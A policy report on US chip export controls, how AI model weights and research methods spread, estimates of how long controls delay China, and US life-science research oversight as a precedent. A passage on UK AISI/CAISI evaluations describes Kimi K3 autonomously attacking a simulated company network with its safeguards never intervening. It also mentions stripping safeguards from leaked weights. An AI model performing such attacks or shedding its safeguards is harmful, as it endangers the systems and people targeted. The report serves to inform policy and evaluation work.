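# Governing the Spread of AI Research and Model Weights When Chip Controls No Longer Hold

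## What chip controls cover and what they leave out

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on dual-use items, which have legitimate uses but can also cause serious harm or help a rival's military. Since October 2022, BIS has applied these controls to advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. These rules, called chip controls in this report, mainly target China.

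An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running huge amounts of text and other data through it on specialised processors (GPUs) and adjusting the weights until the output improves. Running the finished model also takes chips, but far fewer. Chip controls restrict the hardware for training and running models, but not the research that makes training cheaper, a developer's private methods, the weights themselves or the use of a model over the internet.

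### How the controls work

BIS scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score. Nvidia rates its H200 chip at about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The main entry on the control list covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, with a lower threshold for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Exporters need a licence to send chips that meet either threshold to China. BIS refuses nearly all applications under a policy of "presumption of denial", but applicants have a real chance under "case-by-case review".

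A ban on chips alone would work only until Chinese factories could make their own. The 2022 rules therefore also cut off the tools for designing and making advanced chips, and the components for building those tools (Brookings, *Ball game's over*, 2026). In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on more chipmaking equipment, on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and on certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology.

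Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the firm's data centre is in another country. BIS repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

Chipmakers can design chips to stay within a fixed threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20. Brookings estimates that Nvidia earned $12–15 billion from Chinese customers for the chip in 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close to the American frontier that, according to Brookings, worked well on the H20. BIS extended the controls to the H20 that April, then reversed the decision in July. Chinese authorities responded by telling their companies not to buy it, citing security concerns.

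### Where they stand in December 2026

The H200, a much stronger chip, went through a similar cycle. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China, and on 15 January 2026 BIS moved chips of its class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions that include sufficient supply in the United States, testing by an American third party, and checks on customers and remote users. The anonymous Compute Law Blog puts the ceilings for this class at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second; the H200 is below both.

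Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, but none had been sold by mid-May. Brookings attributes Beijing's refusal partly to industrial policy, since imports would weaken demand for Chinese chips, and partly to distrust, since officials expected Washington to withdraw the H200 once Chinese firms relied on it. In July Beijing partly relented. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) describes a scheme under which companies would apply to buy the chips, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who saw this as temporary relief for a training bottleneck. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes a US commerce official who said that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong by mid-July. *H200 AI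 GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries under Chinese import licences went to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent in August, though each had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in its third quarter and has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). For much of 2026, then, Beijing rather than Washington blocked the chips, which makes it hard to judge the effect of American controls from the number of chips that reached China.

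Chinese firms also rented computing power from data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, which could buy American chips without a licence. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force since 19 November, requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million at one site or across linked sites, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s. The rule also requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion,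 but exempts American-headquartered buyers that meet reporting conditions.

The same rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That earlier rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would have controlled the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, but BIS never enforced it. The US control list now has detailed entries for chips but no dedicated entry for weights.

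Congress may tighten chip controls again. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, and that one of them would bar sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. None of this was law in early December.

The scale of evasion is disputed, and without a count of diverted chips nobody can say whether evasion is limited or the controls are failing. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad, but does not explain what the signs are. Brookings judged in June that the reported evasion was marginal. Since then, US and Singaporean authorities have confirmed investigations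 of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). At a December hearing discussed in McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), senators were still asking how many chips had been diverted.

### Why chips stood in for the whole of AI

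Chip controls could serve as a policy for all of AI as long as training a capable model took a great many chips and only a few factories could make them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, but the figures matter just as much to a government that only wants to stay ahead. A handful of plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Officials can count chips and inspect buildings, and they did not need to track ideas, which are harder to monitor than hardware and were of little use without the chips.

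The weak point in this arrangement is that running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 GPUs or more can run on a cluster of only a few. Anyone who obtains the finished weights therefore skips training, the step that chip controls make harder. Ten thousand H200s would score about 158 million, thirteen times the November limit, so the rule easily covers frontier training. A customer who rents eight H200s to run a downloaded model reaches about one per cent of the limit.

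A few chips can run one copy of a model, which is enough for a small group of users. A country that wants to serve millions of people, or run thousands of copies to do research, still needs chips in bulk. Even after the weights get out, then, chip controls still constrain a rival country somewhat, but they have almost no effect on a small group.

### Four forms of AI knowledge

**Published ideas** are methods that researchers describe in papers and talks or release as code. The important ones here are algorithmic advances, which give the same capability with less computation or more capability with the same computation. Anyone can copy them for free, and US export rules generally don't restrict research intended for open publication, under the fundamental research exclusion. A reader still has to carry out a training run, but needs fewer chips than before. Barnett collects estimates that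 the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a training run that needs 10,000 chips would need about 3,300 a year later. Barnett also points out that leading companies still publish methods for spreading a training run across many smaller sites, which weakens the assumption that training needs one big, visible site.

**Unpublished methods and know-how** are what a developer has learned and kept to itself, including its data mixture, training settings, internal code, record of what failed, and staff's judgement. This knowledge varies greatly in how easily it spreads. One engineer can explain a decisive trick in a sentence, while the skill of keeping a training run on tens of thousands of chips from failing may move only when a team moves. Barnett thinks the number of researchers who can advance the frontier is still fairly small,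 which makes people a plausible point of control, though less so once AI systems do the research. The recipient saves months of failed experiments and some computation but, as with a published idea, still needs enough chips for training, so this knowledge is most useful to an organisation that already has a large data centre.

**Model weights** are the finished product. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, at about one terabyte. A file of that size takes a little over two hours to transfer over a gigabit connection and fits in the memory of a single server with eight H200s. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge, train it further on a modest budget and strip out its safeguards. The developer cannot take the weights back. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem even for a model that never left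 the company, because ordinary training leaves many copies spread across many chips.

**Hosted access** means using a model on its developer's servers without receiving the weights. It differs from the chip rental that the November rule restricts, in which customers run their own model on someone else's machines. Users of a hosted model need no AI chips and can do whatever the developer permits. They can copy only the model's answers, and the developer can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. However, another developer can use those answers for distillation, which means training a second model on them so that it acquires some of the first model's abilities. Distillation requires chips, though usually far fewer than matching the original from scratch, and closing the account afterward does not undo it.

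### Slowing a rival and stopping criminals

Governments cite two aims for restricting AI, often together: slowing a rival state, and keeping dangerous abilities, such as help with building a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid, away from criminals and terrorists. The November rule serves the first aim. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies it by the military and intelligence work that advanced models could support, and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

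No realistic rule can keep AI from a rival state that already has engineers, money and many chips, so the rule has to aim for delay. It can succeed despite leaks if they are small relative to the rival's needs. Brookings estimates that Chinese models are several months behind American ones. Headquarters and nationality are crude tests for such a rule, but they are at least relevant.

A criminal group needs only one sufficiently capable model and a few chips, so a single leak can be enough. Delay helps only if defenders use the time. Filtering by nationality is close to useless, because the group may consist of citizens working in their own country, where no export takes place.

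The aims of holding back a rival and preventing criminal misuse can conflict. A secret method that halves the cost of training is valuable to a rival but useless to a gang without a data centre. A rival may learn nothing from an open-weight model somewhat behind the frontier, but a gang could use it and remove its safeguards. Closely monitored hosted access works rather well against crime, but it still lets a rival's companies use the model and distil from it. American rules alone also cannot prevent criminal misuse, because the major Chinese models are open, as Brookings notes, and anyone can download them whatever BIS decides about chips.

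### Six questions for any regime

We can use six questions to compare rules as different as a chip licence and a journal's decision to hold back a paper. Most of these questions have fairly clear answers for chip controls.

| Question | Answer for chip controls |
|---|---|
| What does the regime control? | Chips above a performance score, the equipment to make them, and related memory, software and technology |
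| What triggers review? | An export, re-export or transfer to a listed country, company or use |
| Who decides? | BIS, on a licence application |
| What force does the decision have? | Legal force: supplying a controlled chip without a required licence is an offence |
| Does it bind people abroad? | On paper, yes, including some foreign-made goods; in practice BIS needs the host government's help |
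| Can anyone recall a mistaken release? | Seldom, but a chip is one object that ages, and an overseas data centre may need a new licence when its customers change |

The last two answers depend on controlling a physical object, and knowledge is not one. Three existing regimes try to control knowledge. Under US policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC), funders and research institutions identify life-science work whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm, and manage the risk. Publication review means examining a finding before its release. In the best-known case, a US advisory board examined two papers on H5N1 bird flu in 2011 and 2012 before journals printed them. Deemed-export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

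## Estimate how much time chip controls buy

Chip controls can only delay a rival state. Anyone designing rules for AI knowledge needs a rough estimate of that delay, because leaked methods or weights can shorten it and secrecy might extend it.

### From a chip advantage to a delay

Suppose a leader has G times as much computation as a follower, and both know the same methods. Algorithmic advances multiply what the follower can do with each unit of computation by a factor a every year. New chips multiply its computation by a factor h every year. After T years the follower can do (a × h)^T times as much as today, and it reaches the leader's present level when that number equals G. Taking natural logarithms gives:

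T = ln(G) / (ln(a) + ln(h))

If the leader has a tenfold advantage (G = 10), and the follower's methods improve threefold a year (a = 3) while its computation doubles each year (h = 2), the follower improves sixfold a year and needs about 1.3 years to make up the difference. It would need about 2.1 years if its methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, and about half a year if they improved 60-fold. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any particular country.

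A leader could gain roughly ten months (the difference between 1.3 and 2.1 years) by withholding algorithmic advances, if secrecy did cut the follower's yearly improvement from 3 to 1.5.

The table gives the delay in months for other chip advantages, with the follower still doubling its computation every year.

| Chip advantage (G) | a = 1.5 | a = 3 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
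| 7 | 21 | 13 | 5 |
| 10 | 25 | 15 | 6 |
| 31 | 38 | 23 | 9 |

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the chip advantage adds the same amount of time, a little under five months when a = 3. Even a very large advantage adds only a year or two.

The formula gives the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, but the leader will have advanced by then. If both sides improve at the same rate, the follower stays T years behind indefinitely. The formula also assumes that both start with the same methods. If the leader has unpublished methods worth another factor of 3, its total advantage rises from 10 to 30, and the delay rises from 1.3 to 1.9 years. Keeping existing methods secret adds to whatever the leader gains by withholding new ones.

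The estimate also leaves out several other factors. A follower that steals the leader's weights catches up immediately, and one that distils the leader's model closes part of the gap. Capability also varies by field, so a country can be level with the leader in coding and well behind in something else. And a follower that has matched the leader's model may still lack the chips to run it for many users.

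It is also unclear what to count as G. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China will be only three to six months behind, although America has five times the computation. With G = 5, a = 3 and h = 2, the formula gives almost eleven months. The estimates differ partly because each country's chips are divided among many companies. The leading American developer trains its models on its own share of the chips, so a ratio of national totals can overstate its advantage over the best-equipped Chinese developer.

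### How much of the delay comes from the controls

American companies would have more chips than Chinese ones even without export controls, because they spend more. The time the controls buy is Chinese companies' delay with the controls minus their delay without them.

The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that computation costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without sanctions. It also cites public reports that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. With a = 3 and h = 2, the higher price accounts for about three months of delay and the lower spending for about nine. The controls probably cause more than three months of delay, since companies cannot spend money on chips that nobody is allowed to sell them. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the shortage at Chinese labs to both export controls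 and limited capital.

Figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, imply a much larger effect. It estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if Washington banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. If Washington approved the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, the ratio would fall below 4. Raising the ratio from 4 to 31 adds about 14 months in the formula. This is a best case for the controls because it assumes perfect enforcement and counts only one year's new chips, not those each country already has.

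The same formula, with the same rates of progress, gives three to fourteen months depending on what the controls are compared with. The answer is probably in between, since the US government approved some H200 sales in 2026 and smuggling continued.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so widely

The range of 3 to 60 times a year that Barnett cites comes from studies that measure different things. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the computation models needed to predict text equally well fell by a factor of about 3 a year between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) reached the figure of 60 by comparing the computation used to train successive models with the same scores on broad capability tests.

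Test scores capture improvements that measures of text prediction miss. After the main training run, developers train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems step by step, which can raise its scores sharply for little extra computation. Later developers also have better data, some of it written by stronger models. A developer that uses the outputs of last year's best model to match it will look extremely efficient, although it could not have reached that level first with so little computation.

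The catch-up rate fits the delay formula better, because the follower is aiming at a level that someone else has already reached. But using it makes secrecy look less useful. Halving a from 3 to 1.5 added ten months of delay in the example above, while halving it from 60 to 30 adds only one. A leader would have to block most of what makes catch-up that fast to gain much time. If nearly all of the difference between 60 and 3 came from copying, and the leader could stop the copying, the follower's delay would grow by almost ten months.

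Efficiency gains help the leader too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect from a performance effect. Suppose a new method cuts the computation needed for any given capability to a third. More developers can then reach the existing frontier, which is the access effect. The leader can use the same method in its largest training run and get a model that would previously have taken three times as much computation, which is the performance effect. If the leader and its rivals all adopt the method, the ratio of their effective computation stays the same. On this account, the developers with the most computation tend to discover new capabilities first, and others reach them later.

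Publishing a method therefore does not necessarily make the leader lose its position relative to a rival state, but it does let smaller organisations reach a dangerous capability sooner. If the leader keeps the method secret, it gets the performance effect without the access effect until someone else finds the method.

### Research on methods needs fewer chips than training

How long a secret lasts depends partly on how much hardware a rival needs to rediscover it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of the time. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation used in all the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

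Many of the 36 innovations needed very little computation. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight GPUs. Nine innovations took almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training whole models. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a technique for spreading a training run across many GPUs, needed the equivalent of about 50 Nvidia H100 chips.

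Barnett then estimated that researchers could still have developed about half of these innovations if limited to eight H100s, and also about half if limited to the total operations used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. He concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states already have enough hardware for this kind of research. In the formula's terms, the controls raise G and lower h but hardly change a.

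The study probably understates the computation that research takes. Papers leave out most failed experiments, and other researchers often test the methods at larger scale later. The catalogue also omits the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with everything that happens after the main training run. On the other hand, researchers who were short of chips would use them more carefully than researchers did for these papers.

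The computation needed for innovations is also rising. Among those that took a significant amount, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. Both outpaced the fall in the price of computation, about 1.3-fold a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation would need around 1,000 H100s. He thinks caps at that level might slow research. However, the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres starts at 760 H200s, so customers below the threshold could still do much of this work.

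The catalogue also helps to judge the assumption that secrecy could cut the rate a from 3 to 1.5. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3, and the other 12 came from outside the company. If all 17 had counted equally and DeepSeek had known only its own, a rate of 3 would have fallen to about 1.4. Developers tend to cite their own work, as Barnett notes, so the true share from outside may be higher. But some of those 12 came from other Chinese researchers, and DeepSeek would have rediscovered others. A rate of 1.5 is therefore close to the lowest that secrecy could achieve, and ten months is close to the most time it could gain in that example.

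All of this describes research by people. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has studied research in which AI does part of the work. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up likely comes from AI helping with the research. METR measured improvement at tasks, not computation saved, so its estimate does not translate directly into a value for a. But if the faster pace holds, a six-month lead contains as much progress on those tasks as a one-year lead did before.

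Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The company evidently thinks some of its knowledge would save a competitor time.

Barnett's finding that hardware hardly limits research may not hold for AI systems that do research, because they also run on chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI computation at nine to one and argues that it matters more than a few months' lead in research. More chips can run more of these systems and more experiments at once. If so, *a* depends on the number of chips, and the leader's methods improve faster than the follower's. The formula treats *a* as fixed, so it would underestimate the delay.

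### Measured gaps between American and Chinese models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has directly measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it matched two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models that performed equally well. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

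Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models that came before these two. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would make the same jump as quickly.

An early test came on 16 July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with the weights to follow by 27 July. A week later, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint evaluation, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome. A model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack, in stages such as crashing the program and taking control of its memory. The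 last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

The other part was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It would take a human expert around 20 hours. The score for the leading American models on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
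|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Vulnerabilities taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack on average. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The institutes concluded from its one complete run that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone directs it to and gives it network access.

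UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than those of other models. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built attack path. The institutes also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, so the practical gap for a criminal choosing between them and Kimi K3 may be smaller than the table suggests. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, interpret the results as showing a real but narrowing gap.

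The assessment gives scores rather than months, so it can't be used to check the formula directly. It suggests that Moonshot had not yet repeated the jump in hacking ability at the frontier. Other tests show a smaller gap. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, used long attack scenarios that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has now done the same, though the best closed models remain more reliable.

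Estimates of the gap differ even for a single model. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. AISI had put the same model five months behind on its short hacking tasks. The model lagged further on the simulated network, where it did worse than a model seven months older that was itself behind the frontier.

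Chinese models look closer to American ones when the gap is measured as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models trailing by 6% in June 2026, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the figure at around 3%. These percentages are hard to convert into time, because when the best models approach the top score on a test, the gap in scores shrinks even if the leaders are still improving quickly at harder work.

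Later estimates of the gap in months are longer. In *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency in November, Dan Wang estimates that American developers lead by six to nine months and have roughly seven times as much computation as China. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Both are judgements about models in general, not test results like AISI's.

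Wang's two figures provide a check on the formula. With a = 3 and h = 2, a sevenfold advantage gives a lead of 13 months, well above his six to nine months. The formula would match his lead if the follower's methods improved by a factor of 7 to 25 a year, which is inside Barnett's range. It would also match if a stayed at 3 and the advantage in training computation were only about 2.4-fold to 3.8-fold, because American chips are spread over more companies and customers.

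The measured gaps fit both explanations, but the two call for different policies. If Chinese developers are catching up through fast-improving methods, some of them copied, protecting knowledge could lengthen the lead. If the leading American developer has a smaller advantage than the national totals imply, secrecy would matter less than how many chips that developer can use.

### The case that chip controls still bind

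The best evidence that the controls work is how few advanced chips China can make. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), Somala and Bye of the research group Epoch AI multiply the performance of Huawei's chips by the number produced, and estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve greatly by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up, because export controls constrain its most important ways to expand.

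David Feith, in a statement published by the Hudson Institute, says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. That share is lower than Somala and Bye's figure implies, but it compares Huawei with all American production rather than Nvidia alone.

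Moonshot suspended new subscriptions because it lacked computing power, according to *US-Chinese AI model*, Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of a South China Morning Post article. In the article, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that chip controls have slowed the expansion of Chinese AI but have not stopped its development.

Some supporters of the controls consider that benefit more important than a lead in months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025, which was too early, but argued that America would keep its advantage in total computation. A country with more chips can use more AI in its economy and armed forces even when both sides have equally good models.

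Chinese developers have so far made up part of the shortage with smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, reports that Washington and the American labs moved against all three in November, and he expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to about nine. If China had to rely on its own chips and the ratio rose from Parrack's 9 towards Somala and Bye's 25, the formula would add about seven months. The rise would take years, because China keeps the chips it already has. It is also too early to see the effect of the new measures.

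*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) objects that a lead in large models is the wrong thing to protect. It points out that Chinese companies trained DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large on chips that complied with the export rules. Many military uses also need far less computing power. Ukrainian forces run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Controls on advanced chips may slow the development of a rival's best general-purpose models without affecting systems like these.

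### The case that they speed up Chinese substitutes

Opponents of the controls point to Huawei's phones. After the United States cut Huawei off from American chips, the company designed its own. In September 2023 it announced the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Brookings considers the phone fully competitive with American products and treats it as a precedent for AI chips.

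*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, has the most detailed figures on this side. It estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. Making millions of processor dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips would take at most 20,000 wafers a month. On that forecast, China is on track to meet a large domestic demand for dies. But a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which the American controls cover too, and a large number of dies does not make up for the performance gap that Feith describes.

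A shortage of compute may also push Chinese developers to find better methods. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Chinese labs are narrowing the gap by being more efficient. Barnett thinks it plausible that strict limits on computation would lead researchers to innovations that need less of it. If so, the controls raise a as well as G, which cancels some of the time they gain.

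The formula shows how strong these side effects would have to be to cancel the delay that controls add. Without controls, G = 4, a = 3 and h = 2 give a delay of nine months. If controls raise G to 31, as in the Institute for Progress estimate, Chinese computation would have to grow 28-fold a year to bring the delay back to nine months. If they only make chips 60% more expensive, as the AI Futures Project estimates, G rises to 6.4, and growth of about 3.7-fold a year would be enough. The argument about substitutes is thus much stronger against leaky controls than against tight ones. It is also stronger over a decade than over two years, since a domestic chip industry keeps growing after the controls have had their first effect.

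The 2022 controls may well have started China's effort to replace American chips, but that effort has continued since they were relaxed in 2026, and selling chips to China now would not necessarily slow it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the decision to sell H200s helped Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but did not appear to change China's push to make its own chips. The Institute for Progress had likewise expected such sales to add to China's chip supply but do little to slow its domestic production. Beijing's refusal to let companies buy the H200 for much of 2026 supports that view.

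## Define which knowledge needs oversight, as life-science rules do

Withholding methods could add some months to a rival's delay. But no government can examine every AI paper, private training recipe and model, so officials need a definition to help them choose the few that deserve review. American biologists and officials have worked on the same problem for more than twenty years, trying lists of experiments, lists of pathogens and, since July 2026, a general test of risk.

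### Seven experiments and fifteen agents

In 2004 a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out. These experiments would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, make it spread more easily, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or help someone turn it into a weapon. The committee defined all seven by their results, whatever the organism or laboratory technique.

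The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in the same year to advise federal agencies on the oversight of biological research, but NSABB cannot give them orders. In 2007 it proposed a criterion that became the basis for the official definition of DURC. Research qualified if people could reasonably expect it to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. NSABB also kept a revised list of seven effects to show where such research was likely to be found. Without the word "directly", the rule would have covered most of microbiology, because almost any finding in the field could contribute to a weapon after enough further work.

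Agencies had no general duty to apply the criterion until after two federally funded groups submitted their H5N1 bird flu papers in 2011. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, the dispute over the papers exposed weaknesses in the federal checks, and the government responded with policies that gave funders, institutions and scientists regular duties.

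The first of these policies, in 2012, required federal agencies to screen the research they funded. The second, in 2014, placed duties on the universities and other institutions that received the money. Under both, a project needed review only if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus, and could produce one of seven listed effects similar to NSABB's. Reviewers then decided whether it met the definition of DURC. Researchers could see at once whether their organism was on the agent list, but the list left a lot out, including all coronaviruses.

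Officials dealt with some of the missing pathogens separately. In 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, according to *High Risk Research* (2026) by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. Guidance in 2017 replaced the pause with a special review for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are pathogens that someone has made more transmissible or more virulent, and that could spread uncontrollably among people and cause severe disease. Reason (2025) reports that the review panel saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged.

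In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) merged all these rules into one policy with two categories. The first covered DURC, with more agents and nine effects, and the second covered enhanced pandemic pathogens. More studies would have needed special review, though the policy was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

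### What the 2025 order changed

The merged policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to COGR, an association of research universities. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. The order also gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime.

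The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, came more than ten months late. It replaces the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. First, the research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, which are close to the effects NSABB listed in 2007. Second, it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy has no list of agents, so the first condition can apply to any microbe or biological toxin that causes harm.

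Without a list, the second condition has to separate dangerous work from ordinary work, and scientists disagree about what that condition means. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In the same article, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, says the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that stopping research defined this broadly would weaken the response to future outbreaks.

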